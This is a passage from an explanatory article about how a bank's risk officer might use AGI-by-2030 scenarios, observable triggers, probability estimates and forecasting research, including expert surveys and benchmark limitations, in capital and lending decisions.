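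Sarma and colleagues also describe an argument risk officers will recognise: preparing too much costs less than preparing too little. They point out that it can justify almost any spending on precautions if taken to extremes. The costs are easy to overlook because nobody sees the useful projects the money could have paid for. For the bank, those might be loans to sound businesses that happened to rent offices.

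### Triggers an outside firm can observe

The staged plan depends on choosing the right trigger in advance. If the trigger fails under rapid progress, the bank will have spent £4 million and still lose £60 million, which is worse than if it had waited. The trigger also has to come early enough. If the second stage takes a year, a trigger that comes six months before the losses is too late. Mosca's inequality makes the same kind of comparison.

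Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is far away: AI systems can complete on their own software projects that last several weeks, or AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They address both mainly to the US government, which might persuade AI companies to share what they know, whereas a bank would have to work with less information.

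For the software trigger, a risk officer could start with METR's published time horizons. The trigger is two working weeks, or 80 hours, which is 2.3 doublings from the minimum of 16 hours that METR estimated in March 2026. At one doubling every 89 days, AI would have reached 80 hours in October 2026, and at one every seven months it would do so in July 2027. METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, so AI may already have met the trigger without anyone being able to show it.

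The bank could run its own test instead. It could choose ten finished software projects that each took its engineers at least two weeks, give the original instructions to an AI system and check the results with the tests the engineers had to pass. The projects are private, so the system is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. If the bank requires eight successes out of ten, a system that succeeds on half of such projects has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. A system that succeeds on 80 per cent of them still has about a one-in-three chance of failing, so the bank should repeat the test with other projects before relying on the result.

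The research trigger is much harder to observe, partly because it is unclear what "half" refers to. Suppose AI writes 80 per cent of a company's code, and coding takes up 40 per cent of its researchers' time. AI has then automated 80 per cent of the work if the measure is code, but 32 per cent (0.8 × 0.4) if it is researchers' time. Sarma and colleagues say that the companies are best placed to track this but may be reluctant to publish it, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

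In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. According to the Institute for Progress, the letter implies that these companies are close to fully automating the research. The institute found evidence of rapid progress toward full automation, but said its effect on the speed of AI development is less well understood. Such a letter is a good reason for the bank to hold a review, although it doesn't measure the share of research that AI has automated.

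The bank could not use either trigger to predict when its tenants will leave. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security policy on what AI has been shown to do, and jobs policy on what happens in the labour market. The bank can divide its own triggers the same way (the thresholds here are only examples).

| Trigger | Where the bank sees it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes the ten-project test twice | Its own quarterly test | Security staff shorten repair deadlines |
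| Professional firms renew less than 70% of expiring office space for two quarters | Landlords' reports | No new office loans longer than five years |
| Salaries from law and accountancy firms fall 5% in a year | Customers' current accounts | Lower limits on new mortgages |
| The AI supplier is unavailable for a full day | The operations log | The second supplier takes over some work |

The bank can collect the lease and salary figures itself, and they measure what threatens its loans, but they respond late. Sarma and colleagues warn that job losses could be sudden and that governments need to prepare support for workers years ahead. The first £4 million has to pay for similar preparation at the bank, so that it can change its lending rules within weeks of a trigger.

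Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but no single achievement led to a major policy change. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and they disagree about what it means once AI crosses it. Still, a trigger that leads only to another meeting is easy to ignore. A reasonable compromise is to automate the steps that are cheap and reversible, such as pausing new ten-year office loans, and have the board decide on the rest within a month.

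### The paper for the board

The board paper can fit on two pages. In it, the risk officer would ask this bank's directors to spend £4 million now, authorise another £8 million if specified triggers occur, and accept that the total cost could be £22 million if progress is rapid. The officer would also show that waiting could leave the bank short of capital, and name the person responsible for each action.

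APRA found that many boards are keen on AI's benefits but lack the technical knowledge to challenge managers about its risks. A board paper about lease renewals and mortgage defaults would suit these directors better than one about model architectures. They would still need someone independent of the bank's AI programme to check the assumptions behind the numbers.

Some decisions can't wait for a board meeting. After nine roundtables with more than 380 financial organisations, Australia's regulators told boards to decide before an incident who can order a shutdown and which systems to restore first, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI*. The regulators also want boards to test these arrangements in realistic exercises.

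### What supervisors require and what firms have done

Under the EU's Solvency II rules, insurers must regularly assess their own risks and capital needs, and the European Banking Authority's guidelines on stress testing include reverse stress tests. These rules largely let each firm choose which emerging risks to consider. Supervisors have begun to ask about AI, but mostly about cyberattacks and technology failures, not about how AGI would affect borrowers' jobs.

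In January 2026 a committee of British MPs urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests, as Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported. The MPs were concerned about market shocks that automated systems might trigger. In April the Bank of England's deputy governor replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that the Bank was analysing a range of economic and market outcomes from AI and working to include AI in cyber and operational tests. She also mentioned two published scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. Banks can use these right away because an industry group wrote them for firms' own testing.

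By November the plan was firmer, with the Bank of England set to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Deputy governor Katharine Braddick also called a loss of investor confidence in AI "a very live part of our supervision", Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That risk most closely matches the table's slow-progress column, where the loans to data centres fail.

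APRA also plans its first stress test of AI-driven disruption for 2027. *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reports that 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore, which could make it harder for Australian authorities to deal with a failure. *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026) reports that APRA's plan for 2026–27 includes reviews of AI governance and of preparations for quantum computing. In April, however, APRA had said it was not proposing additional AI requirements at that stage.

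The European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October 2026 to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките*, a Bulgarian account of a Reuters report. It also asked banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, so that they could shut systems down and restart them in a controlled way. British supervisors have encouraged the largest banks to study backup systems completely separate from their main technology, but these are expensive and the supervisors don't intend to make them compulsory. American regulators were still gathering information in October. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that they were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents.

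No published financial stress test appears to assume AGI, and a test that British insurers took in May 2026 suggests one reason. *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise* (Lister, 2026) describes how the regulator gave them five unfolding disasters (a hurricane, an earthquake, a windstorm, a cyberattack on a supply chain and a market downturn) and sent six updates in under three weeks. Moody's, where Lister works, could help its clients estimate their losses because it had models of such events, including large sets of simulated storms. Nobody has a comparable set of simulated AGI arrivals, so an insurer would have to build its estimate from assumptions, as the bank did.

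There is even less evidence about what firms do with AGI scenarios. FERMA recommends scenario planning, bowtie diagrams and leading indicators to risk managers, but doesn't report that any company has used them to prepare for AGI. Swiss Re has a documented system for collecting signals from its staff, and its institute publishes research on where AI could cause claims. That research describes risks to insurers in general and doesn't show that Swiss Re has changed a price, a policy limit or its own capital because of an AGI scenario. Swiss Re may well have done so without disclosing it, since insurers have commercial reasons to keep such decisions private.

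### When the scenario changes everything

A director might object that the exercise is pointless because a scenario of total transformation gives a single firm nothing to decide. If AGI does nearly all work by 2032 and governments have replaced wages with some other income, office loans and mortgages may no longer exist in any familiar form. If AI kills almost everyone, as in one ending of *AI 2027*, the bank's capital won't matter.

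The objection holds for scenarios in which the bank's actions make no difference. Suppose the risk officer adds a column in which all three actions lose the bank's entire £240 million. Every regret in that column is zero, and the column adds the same amount to every expected loss, so the choice under either of those rules stays the same. The bank can no longer choose by smallest worst loss, because the worst loss is £240 million for every action. The bank should leave that column out of its table, even though governments have good reason to prepare for such a scenario.

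But a transformation by 2032 has to begin earlier, and the bank's choices can still affect how much money it loses along the way. A ten-year office loan made in 2027 will still be outstanding in 2032. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many preparations may not be ready if AGI arrives very soon, and they recommend starting immediately with whatever can be finished quickly. For the bank, that could mean shortening the terms of new loans, practising recovery from backups and deciding who may switch off its AI agents.

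A board that fully believed in the transformation might also want to pay out the bank's capital as dividends before 2030, since shareholders would have little use for it afterwards. Depositors and the supervisor would have good reason to oppose this, because the bank would have no capital left to absorb ordinary losses if the transformation came late or not at all.

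## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The bank's risk officer gave rapid AI progress a 1 per cent chance, and waiting looked cheapest mainly because that figure was so low. Many scenario planners would have told her to leave the figure out. Planners and forecasters have long disagreed about this. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write that planners think there are too many possible futures to judge by anything except plausibility, whereas forecasters believe they can calculate the odds. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who has spent decades testing experts' predictions, and Peter Scoblic writes about uncertainty in national security.

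### The case for leaving them out

There are no past arrivals of AGI from which to calculate a probability, and surveying many people doesn't make up for that. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts to check whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. They add that a question's wording alone can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) write in *A Better Crystal Ball* that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing on events three to five years away. The end of 2030 falls within that range.

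A probability for AGI by 2030 is therefore unreliable, but some figures may still be better than others. A panel that can't choose between 7 and 12 per cent may have good reasons to reject 0.01 and 99 per cent. Some analysts prefer to avoid the question. Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006) describes a book by three RAND analysts, Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who combine narrative scenarios with quantitative decision methods rather than ask what the future will bring. A bank can do something similar by comparing regrets, which requires figures for losses but not for likelihoods.

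Planners also worry that readers will focus on the most likely scenario. If five scenarios carry probabilities of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent, a busy board may plan for the first, although it has a 65 per cent chance of being wrong and the last may be the most expensive. Scoblic and Tetlock, who want probabilities, agree that an event's probability is a poor guide to its importance. But directors who see no numbers will still favour one future, perhaps the most familiar, and nobody else will know which. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a 2020 RAND report with four scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to implosion. Policymakers can't prepare equally for all four, so they need some idea of which are more likely.

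The remaining argument for leaving out probabilities is that scenarios can prepare people without them. Herman Kahn wanted scenarios to supply "ersatz experience", artificial case histories for people who faced a kind of war that nobody had fought. People can learn from a fire drill without knowing the chance of a fire. This is a good reason to keep numbers out of a workshop, where a figure of 3 per cent might end a useful discussion. It is a weaker reason when the same people have to decide whether to pay for precautions, because that decision depends partly on how likely the event is.

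The UK government's 2026 scenarios don't say how likely each one is, and GO-Science says only that estimating probabilities is "outside the scope of this report". Elsewhere, it explains that scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, which more data or calculated probabilities can't resolve. It also says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another.

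That overlap is probably the best reason for leaving out probabilities. If Slow Burn and Open Frontier can both partly come true, "the chance of Slow Burn" has no clear meaning, and the five probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100 per cent. The scenarios also assume no new policy from the UK government, so any probability would depend on that assumption. It is still possible to estimate the chance of a defined event, such as AI outperforming experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030. GO-Science itself makes looser estimates of this kind, writing that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that it expects the market for the most advanced models to remain highly concentrated.

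### What spending implies

Suppose the bank can spend £3 million to prevent a £30 million loss that will occur only if salaries from professional firms fall by a fifth. If the board cares only about average cost, it should spend the money when the chance of that fall is above 3 ÷ 30 = 10 per cent. If it refuses, it is acting as though the chance were lower, even if nobody has stated a number. According to Lawfare, Henry Kissinger described policymaking in 1973 as placing complicated bets about the future and asked for "estimates of the relevant betting odds".

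Boards don't have to minimise average cost. A board that fears insolvency might spend the £3 million at a 4 per cent chance, and one that minimises its worst regret doesn't use a probability at all, so an outsider can't infer an exact probability from a budget. But someone still has to choose which scenarios to compare, and that choice can depend on how likely they seem. The bank's table leaves out an asteroid strike, presumably because the risk officer thinks one too unlikely.

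Stating a probability lets other people check it. In a study published in 2005, Tetlock found that political experts struggled to beat random guesses, and that events they had called certain happened only 80 per cent of the time. He could not have measured that overconfidence if they had only called the events "plausible". With stated numbers, other people can also check whether experts learn from events. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the resulting book, Collins reports that when events surprised them, the experts who were surest of their theories changed their estimates by about 19 per cent of the amount that the rules of probability required, and more open-minded experts by about 59 per cent. If the evidence required a drop from 60 to 40 per cent, the confident group would have gone to about 56 and the others to about 48.

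Tetlock later recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes a data set of over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, all scored by the Brier rule. Scoblic and Tetlock report that the best volunteers scored 30 per cent better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock is describing his own team's success, but the scoring rule was the agency's. The result is good evidence that people can put useful probabilities on unique political events. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so for AGI by 2030, because tournament questions typically covered months rather than years.

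### Why a detailed story seems likelier

The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction error, and scenarios encourage it because writers make a story convincing by adding events. Even if each step in a seven-step story has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has only about a 21 per cent chance.

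| Step | Chance that the story is still true |
|---|---|
| A company builds AGI by 2030 | 80% |
| It sells the system to other firms | 64% |
| Law firms adopt it within two years | 51% |
| They cut staff | 41% |
| They give up office space | 33% |
| Their landlords default | 26% |
| The bank runs short of capital | 21% |

The whole story has a probability of 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21. Each step would need a probability of about 91 per cent for the story to have an even chance. *AI 2027* has far more than seven steps. But the chance that the bank runs short of capital is at least 21 per cent, because a recession could cause the same shortage without AGI. The board therefore needs to ask how likely a shortage is from any cause, as well as how likely the story is.

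The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested professionals on this in July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of their 115 participants were analysts, and many had used scenarios. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. In a similar test, 245 Canadian students judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, either alone or after a California earthquake.

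| Outcome | Who answered | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (invasion of Poland) |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (sharp rise in oil prices) |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (Californian earthquake) |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although an extra condition can only make an event less likely. Each person saw only one version, as a board usually does when it reads a scenario.

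Another of their experiments suggests that the causal link produces the error. When they asked students about a man chosen at random, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to an unrelated man, the share fell to 29 per cent. Some of these errors may come from the wording, because a forecaster who read the question as "if Russia invades Poland, how likely is a suspension?" would be right to give a higher number. Tversky and Kahneman doubt that people choose this reading deliberately, and suggest that the higher conditional estimate raises their answer. Later research confirmed that the error becomes much rarer when people think in frequencies. A risk officer can therefore ask the panel to imagine 100 versions of the next four years, then estimate in how many the landlords default, and in how many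 of those AGI is the reason.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by telling stories also underrate outcomes that can happen in many separate, unlikely ways. If the bank's AI supplier could fail in ten independent ways, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26 per cent. That is higher than the chance of the seven-step story, although no single failure would make a memorable scenario.

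Scoblic and Tetlock cite psychological research showing that people who have imagined a scenario tend to consider it more likely and then see more evidence for it. To use invented figures, a panel that works through one scenario at a time might give slow progress 50 per cent, continued progress 45 and rapid progress 25, which add up to 120. Tetlock's tournament team trained its forecasters to avoid such totals. Scaling the three figures down to total 100 gives about 42, 37 and 21, but it can't correct a bias that affected one scenario more than the others.

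### Forecasting questions instead of whole stories

Scoblic and Tetlock propose keeping the scenarios and assigning probabilities to short-term questions drawn from them. Each question must pass what they call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" also fails unless the questioner specifies a test for AGI.

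For the scenario in which China triumphs by 2050, they suggest asking whether China would control a certain Taiwanese-held island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its state television would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. One answer would mean little, but if the forecasts for all three moved the same way, the government could reconsider its strategy before the events happened, which an ordinary trigger wouldn't allow.

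Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) built on the idea in *Future Indices*, which linked crowd forecasts about technology and security to scenarios for 2025. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman set out a fuller procedure for RAND and Metaculus in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A team breaks each scenario into drivers and signals, turns the signals into questions, and keeps the most informative ones. It then feeds the forecasts back into the scenarios, and reconsiders the scenarios when an answer contradicts an important assumption.

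The weak point is the link between a question and its scenario. Scoblic and Tetlock admit that analysts are poor at recognising which events matter. They cite an analysis of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that the cables' writers often misjudged the historical importance of current events. A forecaster can be proved right about the island within months, but it will take decades to establish whether control of the island was a sign of Chinese dominance in 2050.

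Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a probability alone, such as 20 per cent, does not show what their own choices would change. They recommend conditional questions about how AGI timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic policies. A bank has little influence over when AGI arrives, so its most useful conditional questions are about what happens to its customers afterwards.

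### AGI by 2030, worked through

The bank can make "AGI by 2030" checkable by asking whether an AI system on general sale by the end of 2030 will pass the bank's own test, which consists of most of the tasks in its corporate clients' ten most common office jobs. The panel then estimates the chance that salaries from professional firms will fall by a fifth by the end of 2032, once assuming that such a system exists and once assuming that it doesn't. It gives ranges because its members disagree. All the figures are invented.

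| Question | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists by the end of 2030 | 10% | 30% |
| Salaries fall by a fifth, if it does | 20% | 50% |
| Salaries fall by a fifth, if it doesn't | 2% | 5% |

With all the low figures, the chance that salaries fall is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 4 per cent. With all the high ones, it is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 19 per cent. The board's threshold for spending £3 million was 10 per cent, which lies within this range, so the estimates don't settle the decision. If the other two figures stay at their midpoints, raising the chance of the system from 10 to 30 per cent adds about six percentage points to the result, and so does raising the chance that it cuts salaries from 20 to 50 per cent. The bank would therefore gain about as much from studying how quickly its clients adopt AI, which it can start doing by talking to them, as from learning when AGI will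 arrive.

It can also choose an early indicator, such as whether its ten largest accountancy clients together hire fewer than half as many graduates in 2027 as in 2026. Suppose the panel initially puts the chance that salaries will fall at 10 per cent, and the chance of the hiring cut at 60 per cent if salaries are going to fall and 20 per cent if they aren't. The overall chance of the cut is then 24 per cent (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2). If the cut happens, the chance that salaries will fall rises to 25 per cent (0.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.24). If it doesn't, the chance drops to about 5 per cent.

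By the middle of 2027, news from the clients might lead forecasters to raise the chance of a hiring cut from 24 to 50 per cent. The chance that salaries will fall would then be about 15 per cent, halfway between 5 and 25. That is above the board's threshold, so the bank could act months before it had the final hiring figures.

The same arithmetic can mislead a bank that counts one piece of evidence several times. Three independent indicators of this strength would raise the chance from 10 to 75 per cent. But if the three were graduate hiring, graduate job advertisements and graduate starting salaries, an ordinary recession could move them all, and the correct figure might be close to 25 per cent. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend varied questions for this reason. The 60 and 20 per cent are also guesses, but writing them down lets a later panel disagree with them.

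### What 272 experts' probabilities can bear

The largest recent attempt to put numbers on AI catastrophes comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis.

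For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Without new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the risks.

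| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20 per cent chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons capabilities or doing harm that "could kill millions", but the experts' definition of catastrophe was much broader. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would count, so the study gives no probability for a million deaths.

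Readers can't combine the 18 risks into one overall probability either. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they didn't ask about the combined chance and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either of the first two risks in the table.

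The response scale may have raised the figures. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might put 20 on each, which would give catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. Saeri and colleagues also report that the averages hide sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophe. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. All of them had named it as an area of their expertise, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The 95 per cent intervals reflect variation among the experts who answered, so they do not account for a bias shared by the whole group.

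Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the figures as summaries of belief and 10 per cent as a reference level rather than an objective threshold, and note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Yet they argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and MIT's web page for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the comparison. The figures depend too much on the scale to support that argument, though they can support a weaker one. Even if every figure were five times too high, the top two risks would each still have about a 4 per cent chance of causing enormous harm within five years.

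Comparing the two sets of assumptions is more informative, because the same people answered both times and the average severity fell for all 24 risks. The comparison is a conditional forecast of the kind Sarma and colleagues want, but it fails the clairvoyance test because nobody defined "pragmatic" safeguards and each expert may have imagined different ones.

The experts put the chance of a worldwide catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent, even with safeguards. That is a good reason for the bank to include mass job losses among its scenarios. Multiplying the bank's expected mortgage losses by 11 per cent would be a mistake, though, because its borrowers could lose their jobs without a worldwide catastrophe.

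## Whether scenario exercises work, and where AI strains them

Directors may enjoy a day spent on scenarios of AGI by 2030 and still make the decisions they would have made without it. Testing whether the method works requires comparing people's judgements before and after, preferably alongside a similar group who saw no scenarios. Few researchers have done this. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found only three such experiments, all with students, when preparing *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014).

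### What scenarios do to people's judgement

In one of the three, *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures such as profit margin or market share for a business issue of their choice, and to give a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. For example, a lender who had expected office rents to fall by 5 to 15 per cent might now expect a fall of 0 to 40 per cent. A wider range is an improvement only if the first was too narrow, because anyone can avoid being wrong by giving a range too wide to be useful.

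Schoemaker concluded that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People are too sure of the future they expect, but they also overestimate the likelihood of a detailed story (the conjunction error), so a detailed story about a different future makes them less sure. The two biases may differ in size, so a vivid enough story could leave someone overrating the alternative.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite effect on confidence. They asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts covering five decades, on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker's experiment had no control group, and his students knew more about their subjects, so either difference might explain the conflict. In the third experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios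 reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of a choice changes. Their students also rated their own decisions as better, but this is much weaker evidence than a measured improvement in the decisions would be.

Phadnis and colleagues instead studied people who worked in the field. American transport agencies invited shippers, hauliers, planners and other experts to one-day workshops on what to build for the next 30 years. Each expert answered a questionnaire a few days beforehand, then received one of three or four scenarios at random. Groups of 10 to 15 discussed their scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. The experts answered the same questionnaire again, heard from the other groups, and answered it a third time.

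| Workshop | What experts judged | Pairs of answers | Change from first to last questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of judgements changed; no significant change in confidence |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69% of judgements changed; average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency | Strategies for 13 types of infrastructure | 351 | Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

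Many individual opinions changed over the first two workshops, but the experts became no more or less confident on average. Some of those changes would probably have happened anyway, since people often answer differently when asked the same question twice, but there was no control group to show how many.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect. When experts at the port changed their minds after working with a single scenario, 47 per cent of the changes favoured the investment. The figure was 63 per cent for investments that the group had found useful in that scenario. The scenarios were assigned at random, so the experts' earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the gap. However, each expert's own vote helped decide which investments counted as useful, so the result is partly circular. If the effect is real, bank directors who read only Transformation Economy will tend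 to favour investments that suit that scenario, and they may not realise that reading Slow Burn would have pushed them the other way.

The most confident experts were the least likely to change their minds. They changed about 36 per cent of the judgements they had been surest of, compared with roughly 70 per cent or more of the rest. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty can't become more favourable. Even so, a director who is certain that AGI won't affect mortgages is the most important person for the exercise to reach, and may be the least likely to change position.

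At the federal agency, experts moved towards strategies that left more decisions for later, such as setting money aside for ports without naming projects. Support for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20 to 34 per cent. The 351 answers came from only 27 people, who each answered 13 questions, so they are weaker evidence than answers from 351 people would be. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible strategies, which may have led experts to choose them.

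### Whether organisations do better

Changing a director's mind is useful only if the new opinion leads to better results, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But successful firms can more easily afford planners, and Phadnis and colleagues point out that the study can't rule out this explanation.

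Much of the remaining evidence is anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* gives the example of a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers considered scenarios in which they couldn't depend on Enron for growth, and reduced that dependence before Enron collapsed in 2001. The credit union survived. The scenarios may well have helped, but a cautious manager could have made the same decision without them. Firms that used scenarios and failed are also less likely to be written about.

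A proper test of scenario planning would have to be very large. Suppose it cut a firm's chance of a ruinous loss over ten years from 10 to 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 3,200 firms that used scenarios and 3,200 that didn't (7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.02²), and would have to follow them all for a decade. Firms also practise the method in different ways and rarely publish what they do. Scenario planning could therefore have a worthwhile effect that no one has shown. For a bank, this evidence easily justifies a few days of directors' time, but not a large permanent department.

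### Why AGI forecasts are hard to check

The transport experts had decades of experience with roads and ports, but nobody has comparable experience with AGI. Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter of their RAND review to the problems this causes.

The most basic problem is that AGI has not arrived by any agreed test, so nobody can score a forecast of its date. Older predictions give little reason for confidence. Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 of them and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. AI researchers are not trained forecasters, superforecasters know less about the technology, and no track record shows which group to trust more.

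Forecasters can still be scored on intermediate steps, as *AI 2027* has tried to do. Sarma and colleagues rate how robust different signals are, giving high ratings to trends in computing power, to investment and to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, but a low rating to any particular date. On that basis, a bank has better grounds for saying "sooner than people thought in 2020" than for saying "2030". The high rating for the general movement assumes that surveys, forecasting websites and models are fairly independent. The same chapter warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so several methods could be repeating one error.

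Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI progress, quickly become less useful. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on MMLU, a new multiple-choice test in 57 subjects on which human experts scored about 90. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023, and many later models scored so close together that the test barely distinguished them. Models can also score highly because they have already seen the questions. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 supplied it correctly 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that some questions had been in its training data.

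A saturated test still shows that AI improved, but it can't show how much further the model could go or whether it can do anything besides the test. A system that beats people in 80 per cent of fields might be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent. Private questions and tests that change every month reduce the problem, and the bank's test on its own finished software projects works the same way.

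The best-known forecasting models have had little independent testing. Biological Anchors, published by Ajeya Cotra in 2020 and one of the most influential, estimates when AI developers will have enough computing power by comparing AI with the human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 give forecast dates about five years apart if the computing power behind the largest AI systems grows fourfold each year (4⁵ = 1,024), and about ten years apart if it only doubles each year.

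Critics have examined the model's assumptions, but according to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically tried to reproduce its results or find errors in its code. They compare the field to early climate modelling, before many teams were building competing models. Holden Karnofsky has defended Biological Anchors as a way to set bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it. This use is reasonable because an open model lets a reader change an assumption and see how much the answer changes. A risk officer can do this before quoting any date to the board, and should quote the resulting range.

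### Forecasters with a stake in the result

AI companies influence the measurements as well as the predictions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, not the version it had released. Outside tests often produce much lower scores than developers report.

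The companies may still be right about how fast AI is improving. They are also spending large sums of their own and their investors' money, which is stronger evidence of what they believe than a prediction is. But investors have been collectively wrong before, and a company may have to spend heavily just to avoid falling behind if its competitors turn out to be right. A risk officer can give a company's forecast some weight and also look for a forecast from a source that doesn't sell AI.

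The RAND review discloses that it was drafted by language models from companies it discusses: GPT 5.1 (OpenAI), Gemini 3 Pro (Google) and Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic). It shows no obvious sign of favouring AI companies, since it criticises OpenAI over FrontierMath and Meta over its ranking entry.

Readers cannot easily tell how thoroughly the researchers checked the draft. One chapter reports that two models had scored roughly 85 and 70 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, by February 2026. The next chapter describes leading models as still well below expert level on the same test. Both statements can be true only if experts score close to 100 per cent. People make slips like this too, but a bank that relies on the review for an important figure should check the original source.

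### Forecasts that change events

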